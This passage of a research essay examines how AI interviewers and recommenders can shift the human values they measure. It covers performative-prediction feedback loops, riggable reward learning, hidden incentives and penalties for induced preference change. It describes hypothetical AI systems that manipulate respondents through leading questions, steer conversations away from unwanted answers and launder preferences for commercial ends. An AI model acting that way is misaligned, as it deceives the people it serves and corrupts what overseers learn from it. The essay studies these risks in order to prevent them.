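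The test may need a very large sample. If publication raised support from 42% to 46.8%, as in the illustration, the team would need about 1,700 people per group for 80% power. If the effect were as small as the one Rothschild and Malhotra measured, it would need about 14,600 per group. If only half of the recipients then opened the e-mail, the average effect would halve and the required sample would quadruple to about 58,000 per group. Anthropic's 80,508 participants would be too few for two groups of that size. People who got the e-mail might also tell people in the comparison group about it, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one. In Riyadh, the average man knew 15 of the other 29 in his session, so some men in the comparison group could have heard the true figure before the follow-up call. A team could reduce this problem by randomising whole towns or workplaces,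 but it would then need even more people.

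## Repeating the study when its results feed back into people's values

When a team publishes its findings and then repeats the study, the people it interviews may have reacted to the first report. If the team publishes again, people can react again. Each reaction may be small, but an AI interviewer is cheap enough to run every few months for years, so the reactions could add up.

### Models that change the population they describe

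*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard mathematical account of such loops. A performative prediction is one that changes the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant will default. The bank charges that applicant more interest, which makes default more likely, and later trains its next model on the result.

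In this account, θ stands for the model's parameters, meaning the numbers that fitting the model sets. A study of values can have a model as simple as one number, the average rating that the team reports. D(θ) is the population as it stands after reacting to θ. The team measures this population, fits a new model to it and publishes that one too:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the smallest error on D(θₜ)

For a reported average, the usual error is the mean squared difference between θ and people's recorded ratings. This error is smallest when θ is the mean of those ratings.

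As with a single forecast, a model is at a stable point if it is still the best fit once people have reacted to it. It is at an optimal point if no other model would have a smaller error on the population which that other model would produce. If E(θ, D) is the error of model θ on population D, then for every other θ:

stable point θₛ: E(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ E(θ, D(θₛ))

optimal point θₒ: E(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ E(θ, D(θ))

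Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to values. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another, equally large group hold some value. A model predicts this percentage for each group. For every point that a prediction is above or below 50%, the share of the group holding the value moves 0.2 points in the same direction. The table shows the percentages for the first group, and the second group's are 100% minus those.

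| Model | Prediction | Share who hold the value afterwards | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before anyone reacted | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the smallest error even though it is wrong by almost seven points. It exaggerates the difference between the groups, which makes each group more uniform and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning what people are already like. "Optimal" therefore describes only the size of the error, not whether the change was good for anyone.

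Stable points are also easier to recognise than optimal ones. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a team can check for stability by refitting its model to current data and seeing whether the model changes. To check for optimality, the team would have to know how people would have reacted to every other model it could have published.

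### The condition for settling down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Each symbol limits how strongly one thing responds to another:

- ε is the sensitivity of the population to the model. If raising the reported average by one point raises everyone's rating by half a point, ε is 0.5.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes when the data or the model change.
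- γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best fit. When γ is small, the bottom of the curve is nearly flat, and a small change in the data can move the best fit a long way.

The ratio β/γ limits how far the best fit moves when the population moves by one unit. Multiplying it by ε gives the largest change in the next model that a one-unit change in the current model can cause. If that product is below 1, the distance to the stable point shrinks every time:

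distance after k rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × distance at the start

For a reported average with squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The reports will settle as long as people's values shift by less than the report changes.

The limit can't be relaxed in general, because Perdomo and colleagues found cases at or above it that never settle. In their simple example of a sudden reaction, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so refitting produces the forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. The optimal forecast is one half, even though it is always off by one half.

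Even when the condition holds, the stable point may have a large error. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a problem whose only stable point has the largest error of any point. Refitting converges to it whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. This is a worst case. Perdomo and colleagues had already shown that stable and optimal points are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how strongly the error responds to a change in the data, so the two are usually close if people react only weakly to a report.

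A bigger limitation for research on values is that the theorem defines error relative to the recorded data. If the interview makes everyone's rating five points too high, the best-fitting model's predictions will also be five points too high. The theorem also assumes that people react to a report the same way whatever the team published before.

### An average that settles in the wrong place

Suppose people rate the importance of security from 0 to 100, and the true average is 40. An AI interviewer's questions make every rating 5 points too high. The team publishes the average, and each person moves halfway from their own rating towards it. Then the team runs the study again.

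The outcome depends on whether people have kept the change or returned to their original values by the time they see the next report.

| Study | True average, if people slip back | Report | True average, if the change lasts | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| 2 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 43.8 | 48.8 | 45 | 50 |
| 4 | 44.4 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 5 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 50 | 55 |
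| 10 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 | 67.5 |

If people always start again from their original values, the new true average is 40 plus half the distance from 40 to the report, or 20 + ½ × report. The instrument adds 5, so the next report is 25 + ½ × report. If a report is 50, the next one is also 50, and the true average is 45. Here ε is 0.5, so the gap between the report and 50 halves each time, which matches the theorem.

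The original error was 5 points, but the final report is 10 points above what people valued before the first study. Five of those points are still measurement error, and the other five are a real change in people's values.

### An average that never settles

If each change lasts, people start from their current values instead. Each report is 5 points above the current average, and people move halfway towards it, so the average rises by 2.5 points after every study. By the 23rd study, the true average would be 95 and the report would be 100, the end of the scale.

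With an accurate instrument, the average would have stayed at 40 in both cases. When the reaction lasts, a constant error of 5 points makes people's values drift steadily.

The first two studies produce identical reports in both cases, and even after three the difference is only 1.2 points. A team would need several rounds, or a separate test of how long reactions last, to tell which process it had started.

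### People who become more alike

The average can also stay exactly right while the population changes. Suppose the instrument is accurate, the average is 40, and each person moves 10% of the way towards the average in every round and stays there. The average remains 40. Everyone's distance from it is multiplied by 0.9 each time, so after ten rounds the spread, measured by the standard deviation, is

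0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35% of what it was at the start. Someone who began at 20 would be at 33, and someone who began at 60 would be at 47.

People would also keep the same rank order, so the correlation between the first and last ratings, the usual measure of stability, would be 1 and would not show the change.

A constant error of 5 points moves everyone's rating equally, so it doesn't affect the spread. A team with a biased interviewer could still detect this kind of change if it published and compared the spread as well as the average. The spread would fall even faster in the previous illustration, where people moved half the way each time and kept the change. By the fifth study, it would be a sixteenth of its original size.

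### Agreement between studies is not accuracy

In the case where people slip back, successive reports differ by 2.5 points, then 1.3, 0.6 and 0.3, so the study looks more reliable each time. But the reported figure rises from 5 to 9.7 points above people's original average, and it is always 5 points above their current average.

Repeating the study with the same interviewer can't expose this error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because nothing the team hears at such a point challenges the model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* makes the related point that when outcomes exactly match a forecast that influenced them, an observer may think the forecaster is merely good at predicting.

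*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, lists inflated performance figures among the main risks. One of its examples is a hospital model that predicts which patients will die. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient because of the prediction, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction. Training on such deaths then raises the model's confidence that similar patients will die.

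Disagreement between studies doesn't show that the measurement is faulty, either. When the changes last, both the reports and people's values rise by 2.5 points a round. The team would be right about the trend but wrong about the level, and probably about the cause too.

### How strongly people react

A pull of one half is a lot for a published number. The experiment with invented poll figures suggests a pull of about 0.14. If people slip back to their original values, the report settles at

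40 + 5/(1 − pull)

With a pull of 0.14, that is 45.8, and the true average is 40.8. The study would have changed people's values by less than a point, far less than its measurement error. This is the most reassuring calculation in this section and probably the most realistic for a one-off press release.

The pull could be stronger if findings reach people through a system they use every day. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes a feedback loop in social media feeds. The algorithm learns from people's behaviour and decides what they see, which in turn affects their behaviour. She argues that this exposure may also change their values, though she offers a framework and doesn't measure this. An assistant trained on interview results could create a similar loop. With a pull of 0.9, the report in the illustration would settle at 90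 and the true average at 85.

### How much people forget

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended the theory to populations with memory. In their version, the new population depends on both the latest model and the previous population. ε now has to limit the response to each of them, and refitting converges if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

For a reported average, this means that ε must be below ½, whereas the original theorem only required it to be below 1. People who move half the way and keep the change have an ε of ½, so the reports may not settle. Brown and colleagues give an example with the same behaviour, in which each new model equals 1 plus 2ε times the last one, so at ε = ½ it rises by 1 every round.

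If people never forget, a weaker reaction slows the rise in the average rating but doesn't stop it. With a pull of 0.14, each person keeps 86% of their previous rating, and the average would rise by 0.7 points a round instead of 2.5.

Most people probably keep some of a change and lose the rest. The next table again uses a pull of one half, but varies how much of the accumulated change people have kept when they react to a new report. The team measures their values soon after they react.

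| Share of earlier change that people keep | True average at the fifth study | True average in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 45 |
| Half | 46.8 | 50 |
| 80% | 48.6 | 65 |
| 90% | 49.3 | 90 |
| All | 50 | Rises to the end of the scale |

The last three rows are within 1.4 points of each other at the fifth study but very far apart in the long run, so a team shouldn't extrapolate from a few rounds without measuring how much people forget. Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on forgetting. The shift in value priorities after talking to an AI had largely gone by the next task, while the men in Riyadh kept their higher estimates of their neighbours' support for months.

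Slow reactions are different from lasting ones. In another model that Brown and colleagues discuss, only part of the population reflects the latest report, and the rest stays as it was. If 30% of people in the illustration react to each report, and they react from their original values, the report still settles at 50, but the gap shrinks by 15% a round instead of 50%. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2021) likewise studies people whose past affects how they adapt, but who tend towards a target set by the current model. There is no drift in these cases because people's original values continue to limit how far they move.

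Brown and colleagues also considered refitting the model only after people have finished reacting. This can save effort, since the team fits fewer models, but it would make the lasting case worse. If people kept moving towards the first report of 45, they would all eventually reach it, and the next report would be 50. The average would then rise by 5 points per report rather than 2.5.

Real memory may not follow any of these simple rules. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) analyses stability when the data can depend in any way on every model published so far. Its example is a music platform, where listening habits depend on years of recommendations as well as the latest ones. But the more general the theory, the less a team can use it to predict where its own study will end up.

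### People who react against the finding

If everyone started from their original values each time and moved away from the report by half the distance between the two, the reports would be 45, 42.5, 43.8 and 43.1. They would settle at about 43.3, and the true average would settle at about 38.3. The interviewer would be overstating how much people care about security, while the study made them care less about it.

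Results from a mixed population can be harder to interpret. Suppose a quarter of people move away from the report, the others move towards it, and both groups keep the change. The first five reports would be 45.0, 46.3, 46.6, 45.7 and 43.4. These look like a stable value with some noise, even though by the fifth study the majority would average 45.6 and the minority 16.8, both having started at 40. Fybish and Susnjak cite theoretical work in which online prediction systems can lead people towards either consensus or polarisation. An average wouldn't reliably show which was happening.

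Acting on a finding can also make it untrue. In another example from Fybish and Susnjak, a hospital predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted and prevents this by arranging extra care. A model trained on this outcome will underestimate the risk for patients who don't get the extra care. In the same way, a company might learn that its users fear losing their independence and redesign its assistant to protect that independence. The next study would find less fear. If the company took this as a sign that people no longer cared about independence, it might remove the protection that had reassured them.

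### Groups that react at different speeds

Some people will hear about a finding long before others. Brown and colleagues studied a population in which one group reacts to the current model, another to the previous one, and so on. Refitting still converges under the original condition, ε < γ/β, but more slowly. They also used data on 18,357 people to simulate loan applicants in three such groups. Over the first ten rounds, the group that reacted fastest received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest, even though all three started with identical data.

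A study of values could create a similar difference. If half of the people in the illustration read the first report immediately and the rest read it a round later, the early readers would rate security 2.5 points higher in the second study. A team might publish this as a difference between people who follow the news and people who don't, even though its own report caused it.

Reports can also affect who takes part. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), each group's share of the population changes with how accurate the model is for that group. Suppose half of a study's respondents average 30 and the other half average 50. A reported average of 45 describes the second group better, and some members of the first may decide the study isn't for people like them. If their share of respondents falls to 40%, the true average among respondents rises from 40 to 42, even though no one's values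 have changed.

### Everything else that changes values

People also lose jobs, have children and live through recessions. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add these outside influences to the theory by treating the population as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − α)D(θ) + αPₜ

Pₜ is the part of the population that doesn't react to the model but may change over time, and α is its share. The condition for convergence weakens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is now the smallest share in any round. If at least half of the population never reacts, the rest can be up to twice as sensitive and the results will still converge. In the illustration where people slip back, an unaffected half that stays at 40 would lower the final report from 50 to 46.7 and the true average from 45 to 41.7.

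But the stable point can now move. Lee and Zrnic show that the total extra error from refitting, compared with always being at the current stable point, grows with how far that point moves. Regular studies can therefore keep up with slow social change but will lag behind sudden change. Even a study that keeps up with the stable point can be wrong about people's values.

Outside influences also make the cause of a trend hard to identify. Reports of 45, 47.5 and 50 could come from a study whose influence lasts, or from a study that influences nobody but takes place during a recession that makes people value security 2.5 points more each round.

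One way to separate them is to withhold the results from a random group, which Fybish and Susnjak call a hold-out set. If the study is causing the rise, the held-out group's figure will still be 45 at the fifth study, while everyone else's will be 55. That 10-point difference is how far the study has moved the true average. If a recession is responsible, both groups' figures will be 55. The interviewer's bias cancels out when the groups are compared, so the comparison doesn't reveal the 5-point error.

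Hold-out sets raise serious ethical problems in medicine, where some patients would go without care that a model recommends. Not sending someone a survey report does much less harm, but it would be hard to keep the findings from reaching the held-out group over several rounds.

The numbers in these illustrations are not forecasts. Fybish and Susnjak note that researchers have tested many of the proposed methods only on theoretical models or synthetic data. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify that a real population follows a fixed rule, and they recommend reading their guarantees as conditional statements. A team can still estimate the two quantities that matter most here, how far a report pulls people's values and how much of that change they keep, by surveying informed and held-out groups soon after publication and again just before the next study.

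## Removing a system's incentive to change the values it studies

The loops in the previous section can occur without any incentive. An interviewer's habitual wording may add five points to every rating, even though nobody gains from the error. But if training rewards a system for changing people, the training will favour the questions that change them most.

Suppose, as an invented illustration, that a company uses one AI system both to find out what people want and to provide it. People want either quick answers (A) or help with working things out for themselves (B). Quick answers are easier to provide, so the system earns 10 points for each person who turns out to want A and 4 for each person who turns out to want B. A neutral question splits people evenly, while a leading one gets 80% of them to choose A. The average scores are:

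neutral question: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

leading question: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8

The leading question scores higher, although it reveals nothing more about what people wanted. The average score is 4 + 6p, where p is the share of people who choose A, so anything that raises p raises the average. If training tries many phrasings and keeps those with the highest scores, it will keep the leading question, even if the system has no intention to mislead anyone.

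Rewarding the system equally for A and B would remove this incentive, but rewarding accuracy could create another. Suppose the system gets a point for each final answer it predicts correctly, and has no other information to base its predictions on. It will be right half the time if it asks the neutral question, and 80% of the time if it asks the leading question and always predicts A.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

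Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) formalized the problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They studied systems that learn their reward function, the rule that scores their results, while already acting to score well. For example, a system might learn its reward function by finding out what people want.

Let h be the complete history of what a system did and observed, and let P(R | h) be the probability it gives to reward function R after that history. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. The reward function that the system can expect to learn is then an average over all histories and reward functions:

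expected reward function = Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R

Learning is unriggable if, from every point in the history onwards, this average is the same for every policy. Otherwise it is riggable. The learning in the illustration is riggable because the neutral question gives A and B equal weight, while the leading question gives A 80% of the weight.

Learning is uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts that the system's actions can't alter. In that case, a fixed rule determines the right reward function in each possible environment, μ, and the system just works out which environment it is in:

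P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Learning that doesn't fit this formula is influenceable. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, because a system that can't change the facts can't change the average. An unriggable process can still be influenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues proved that it always has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable process if the set of possible environments is large enough.

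In the main example, a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and accepts the answer. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so it earns a reward of 10 and medicine earns a reward of 1. The kind of learning depends on what the child knows about the parents.

| What the child knows | Effect of choosing which parent to ask | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
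| The parents agree, but on which career is a coin toss | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Can change the answer, but not its odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

A child who knows that the parents disagree learns nothing by asking, and in effect chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lost a point, because that would still leave 9 points rather than 1. But losing that point is a waste whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues proved that when learning is unriggable, the best policy never takes a course of action that is certain to be worse by every candidate reward function.

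They also trained software on a small grid, where it had to walk to a parent to ask. When both parents were going to say "doctor", the software learned not to ask. Without an answer, it gave each career half weight, so it went straight to the banker's money and scored 4.9 points under that weighting. Under the doctor's reward function, it scored −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9. An AI interviewer with a similar incentive might change the subject whenever a respondent seemed about to choose B, and a search for leading questions wouldn't reveal this.

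Even when learning is unriggable, a system can have an incentive to change the values it learns. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides which colour a program plays at chess, and the program gets a point if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one that earns it the point, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program can expect to score more by swapping. Similarly, in an evenly divided population, an interviewer could turn every A into a B and every B into an A without changing the percentages. A team therefore needs to compare individuals' answers as well as the totals.

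### Incentives that a training method can reveal

A system can have an incentive and never act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of an algorithm that predicts what readers will click. The algorithm can become more accurate by learning what readers like, but also by changing their interests or driving away readers who are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learning method wouldn't lead the algorithm to act on it, even with unlimited training.

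To test when programs act on hidden incentives, researchers had a program play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gained half a point at once, while cooperating added a whole point to the next round. They set the program to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should have defected, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. Then they trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large groups, the programs often learned to cooperate, giving up immediate points to gain more later, although the rewards were the same as before.

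The same selection method had a similar effect in a simulated news service. Predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Lerman argues that social media feeds have a related bias, because fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments.

A research team can create a hidden incentive in the same way without writing any training code. Suppose it tries 40 sets of instructions for an AI interviewer and keeps those whose respondents answer most consistently from one round to the next. The team may intend this as a test of reliability, but it also favours interviewers that persuade people of a view and make them hold to it.

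Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the copies among separate environments, so that none of them benefited from its own earlier influence. Rotation brought the prisoner's dilemma program close to its original behaviour in most settings, but did not work well in the news simulation. A team could give each respondent a different version of the interviewer in every round. That wouldn't help if the incentive operates within a single interview, where the interviewer can benefit from a leading question a minute after asking it.

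### Predicting and penalising the change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed estimating a system's effect on people before releasing it. They trained a model on simulated users' past choices to predict how the users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then compared the predicted preferences with two alternatives they considered relatively safe: the users' initial preferences, and the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations.

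One recommender learned to maximise long-term engagement, as measured by users' current preferences. Another learned to suit all three sets of preferences, which penalised it for shifting users' preferences away from the two safe sets. The table shows how well each recommender's content suited users.

| Preferences used to judge the content | Trained for engagement only | Trained with the penalty |
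|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Users liked what the engagement-only recommender showed them, but only because it had changed what they liked. With the penalty, engagement fell by about 30%, and users saw content that also suited their original preferences.

These figures assume perfect knowledge of how people change. The researchers also trained both recommenders on the learned model of users, as a real company would have to. For the engagement-only recommender, the model estimated a total of 7.17 across the three measures, but the true total was 3.36. For the penalised one, it estimated 15.15, and the true total was 15.52. The model ranked the two correctly but greatly overestimated the total for the recommender that changed people more. The users were also simulated, and the researchers had deliberately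 built a setting in which training would exploit the incentive.

The opening illustration shows why such errors matter. Suppose the system loses 0.08 points for every percentage point by which a model predicts it will move people. If the model predicts the leading question's full 30-point shift, the question scores 8.8 − 2.4 = 6.4, less than the neutral question's 7. If the model predicts only half the shift, the leading question scores 7.6 and again beats the neutral one. Training would then favour the kinds of influence that the model underestimates.

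A penalty can also bias research towards what the researchers expected. Suppose the model predicts that 50% of people want A, but 60% now do. An interview that accurately finds 60% scores 7.6 − 0.8 = 6.8, while one that leads people back to 50% scores 7. The system would score higher by confirming an outdated forecast. Krueger and colleagues had warned that removing an incentive to change preferences is different from creating one to preserve them.

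### Whose preferences should set the score

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight ways to address the problem by choosing which version of a person's preferences to score a system with. One was a rule that every version of the person must approve. They found that each method either allowed unwelcome influence in some cases or was so restrictive that the system might do nothing.

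In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially rates this at −100, but seeing them once turns him into a believer who rates every further showing at +100. The result depends on which of Bob's preferences count:

- If each showing counts by Bob's preferences at the time, the system comes out ahead from the third showing.
- If his final preferences count, even a single showing pays.
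- If his initial preferences count, the system has no reason to start. But if Bob was already a believer when it recorded his preferences, it will keep him one, even if he later changes his mind.

Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences can also lead it to change those preferences. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition will encourage him to write, and so turn him into someone who no longer wants to be a poet.

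Making a system short-sighted is only a partial solution. It rules out influence that takes a long time to work, such as gradually changing what someone cares about. But it doesn't rule out clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses people's trust later. A system that planned further ahead would avoid clickbait to keep that trust.

These results are more discouraging for an assistant than for a research interviewer. An assistant has to act on someone's preferences, and a tutor or therapy chatbot is supposed to change people. An interviewer that measures current values can do its job without being scored on what people answer.

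### Evidence from language models

The experiments on recommenders and grids used small simulations and predate today's AI assistants. Newer work studies language models, which are often trained using human judgments. Sharma and colleagues explain that developers commonly train a preference model to predict which responses people prefer, then use its ratings as a reward. Carroll and colleagues (2024) likened this method to scoring by final preferences, because people judge a response after it has had a chance to influence them. Flattery or a confident tone can therefore raise the score.

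Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the response with more potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. This shows that the reward can fail to prevent such influence, but not that it favours influence overall. In real conversations, the most common severe form was the potential to distort people's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

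*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how a model can affect the data that trains it. People compare two of the model's responses and choose the better one, but the data don't record why they chose it. If the model's best responses also tend to promote a brand, people will choose them for their quality, and training will reinforce the promotion too. The same could happen to an AI interviewer whose clearest follow-up questions also tended to mention independence. Reviewers who chose questions for their clarity would train it to mention independence more often, even if nobody at the company cared how people ranked independence.

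*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that knows someone's preferences could slowly shift them in commercially or politically valuable directions. It calls this "preference laundering" because the system would seem to be serving the user's own wishes. The paper presents this as a risk, not a measured effect, but interviews about values would give a company much of the information such a system needs.

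### How the remedies compare

The next table applies three remedies to the opening example. It assumes that half of the people wanted A before the interview and that the model predicts the whole shift.

| What determines the score | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the interview (no remedy) | 7 | 8.8 |
| Values recorded beforehand | 7 | 7 |
| What a neutral interview would have found | 7 | 7 |
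| Answers in the interview, minus the penalty for predicted change | 7 | 6.4 |

If an AI interviewer scores the same whether or not it leads people toward an answer, it has no incentive to lead them, but also none to avoid doing so. The team can give it an incentive to avoid leading people by scoring how well its record of each person matches an earlier questionnaire that it hasn't seen. If 50% of people chose A on the questionnaire and the interviewer records 80% as choosing A, at least 30% of the records don't match. However, this method treats every change of mind as an error, so it suits only a study of current values. The questionnaire may also have influenced people or gone out of date.

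One remedy is to base the system's score on what a neutral interview would have found. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope that contains a system's goal. The system can't manipulate a goal that someone wrote down an hour ago, but if its goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. It can't manipulate the goal if the goal is what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the system on. In a study, the team could randomly assign some people to a fixed, neutral interview that the system has no part in, and calculate the score from their answers.

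The comparison group shows what people would have said as a group, but not what each person would have said. Someone also has to decide what counts as neutral, just as the researchers decided that the mother's answer was the correct one on their grid. If the fixed interview asks leading questions, the system's target will be biased. The system could also influence the comparison group if its members use the same assistant or read the published findings. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so the team would have to settle the details in advance.

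**A penalty for predicted change** needs no comparison group once there is a model to predict the change. But it depends on the model covering every important kind of influence, and it can reward agreement with an old forecast. For research, predicted change is probably more useful as a warning before release than as part of the score.

The team can also keep people's answers out of the interviewer's training. The team would reward the interviewer for asking one question at a time, following up on unclear answers and not introducing labels, whatever people said. The 10 and the 4 would then not affect how the interviewer asks questions.

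The separation has to cover people as well as software. Kanwal and Tran note that designers and institutions, rather than the AI's training, control the structure of an interaction. In an interview, staff write the script, and training affects the improvised follow-ups. A product manager who chose the script that produced the most welcome findings would bring back the incentive to change people's values. Staff should therefore choose the script before they see what answers each version produces.

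Separate training can also fail if the team chooses poor substitute measures. Rewarding long answers or satisfied respondents, for example, may train the interviewer to praise people's opinions. Separation also doesn't prevent accidental influence or remove tendencies that the model picked up in its general training. Even so, it seems the best starting point for a study of current values, because it removes the reward for particular answers without requiring researchers to predict how people change. Researchers can then measure the remaining influence by comparing the results with those from a randomly chosen group given a neutral interview.

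### What is known about present AI interviewers

The experiments in this section show how an incentive could arise, but none of them tested a research interviewer, so they do not show that any current interviewer has one. Anthropic's interviewer is Claude with added instructions, so it has any habits that Claude's general training produced. Claude's praise for respondents in the posted transcripts could come from that training or from the interview instructions.

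Anthropic's findings about people can affect later models, as its work on personal guidance did, but this differs from rewarding an interviewer for getting particular answers. In its description of the interviewer, Anthropic does not say whether respondents' answers or satisfaction ratings ever affect the interviewer's training, or whether researchers compare versions of the interview guide by the answers they produce.

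A company that sells AI benefits from a finding that people welcome AI. This is a reason to check whether an incentive shaped the interviews, but it isn't evidence that one did. To check, outsiders would need to know which measures the company used to score the interviewer and the underlying model, whether any of those measures depended on what respondents said, and how staff chose the final script. A company could publish all of this without releasing transcripts.

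## Monitoring a population for convergence

Removing the incentive to change people doesn't remove accidental influence, so someone still has to check whether a population's values are moving towards what an AI system reports or prefers. A team needs a measurement that the AI has no part in, a record of the AI's own position, and a group of people the research hasn't reached, because repeating the interviews can't answer the question.

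### Changes that look alike

Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, rate the importance of independence on a scale of 1 to 7, and the AI's own rating is 5. The table gives invented figures for the first survey and for four possible results of the second. Spread means the standard deviation.

| | Average of A | Average of B | Spread within each group | Spread of everyone | Average squared distance from the AI |
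|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 3.00 |
| Everyone rises by half a point | 3.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 2.25 |
| Everyone moves a fifth of the way to the overall average | 3.2 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 2.28 |
| The groups approach each other | 3.4 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 2.36 |
| Each group closes ranks | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 2.25 |

The population ends up closer to the AI by about the same amount in all four cases. But when everyone rises by half a point, the average shifts and nobody becomes more like anyone else. When the members of each group become more alike, the overall spread falls by a fifth while groups A and B remain as far apart as before, a pattern that journalists might well describe as polarisation.

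Two formulas explain the figures. For two equal groups with the same internal spread:

variance of everyone = variance within groups + (gap between the groups / 2)²

average squared distance from the AI = variance of everyone + (overall average − AI's answer)²

A team should report the overall average, the spread within groups and the gap between groups separately. To show that the AI is moving people toward its answer, the team should also check whether people who started below that answer rose and people who started above it fell. Regression to the mean can produce both shifts, so they have to be larger than among comparable people the AI didn't reach.

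When a study measures several values, people can also converge in how they rank them or in how sharply they separate them. Someone who rates independence 6 and security 3 ranks them in the same order as someone who rates them 5 and 4, but separates them more sharply. Rahman and colleagues found an average shift towards personal focus after people talked to an AI. They detected no convergence in the direction of people's priorities, but differences in how sharply people separated their values shrank by the next task, relative to the control group.

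The AI's position needs measuring too. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, put questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of values, to four recent models. In one condition, they asked what percentage of "a population of adults" would choose each answer, without naming a country or year. They asked every question ten times and averaged the results. A monitoring team could record a model's default estimates in the same way, though it should also log the model's advice on some standard dilemmas, since that advice may not match the values the model attributes to people.

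The team should then measure everyone's distance from the answers the model gave at the start. If it compared people with each new version of the model, the distance could shrink because the company had retrained the model on recent human answers. The distance from the original answers can also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI use. Daryani and colleagues found that models generally place countries close to their latest surveyed position, but tend to lag several years behind it. A country that returned to its earlier values would therefore move closer to where the model places it, even if nobody there had ever used AI.

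### Convergence that comes from the instrument

Recorded answers can become more alike while people's values stay the same. An AI interviewer that offers everyone the same few labels will have this effect, as will a bias that pushes ratings against the end of the scale. Suppose the scale ends at 7, and a third of people would rate security at 3, a third at 5 and a third at 7. If the interviewer raises every rating below 7 by one point, the ratings become 4, 6 and 7, and their standard deviation falls from 1.63 to 1.25.

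Replacing human interviewers with a single AI can also reduce the recorded spread, because it removes the variance that comes from differences between interviewers. In the Zambian survey of female sex workers, those differences accounted for a sixth of the total variance on average. If one AI had done all the interviews and nothing else had changed, the recorded standard deviation would have been about 9% lower. A team that switched to AI between two rounds could mistake such a drop for convergence.

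More careful answering also reduces the recorded spread, even when people's real ratings have not converged. The recorded variance is the variance of the real ratings plus the variance of the noise. If the standard deviation of the real ratings stayed at 1.00 and that of the noise fell from 0.66 to 0.41, perhaps because people had got used to the questions, the recorded standard deviation would fall from 1.20 to 1.08.

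To guard against these problems, the team can use a short questionnaire that no AI writes, asks or codes, and keep its wording and format the same in every round. It can also ask a random subset of people to answer twice, a few weeks apart. The correlation between their two answers estimates how much of the recorded variance reflects real differences between people. In the last example, that correlation would have risen from about .70 to .86, which would show that the noise had fallen while people's values stayed the same.

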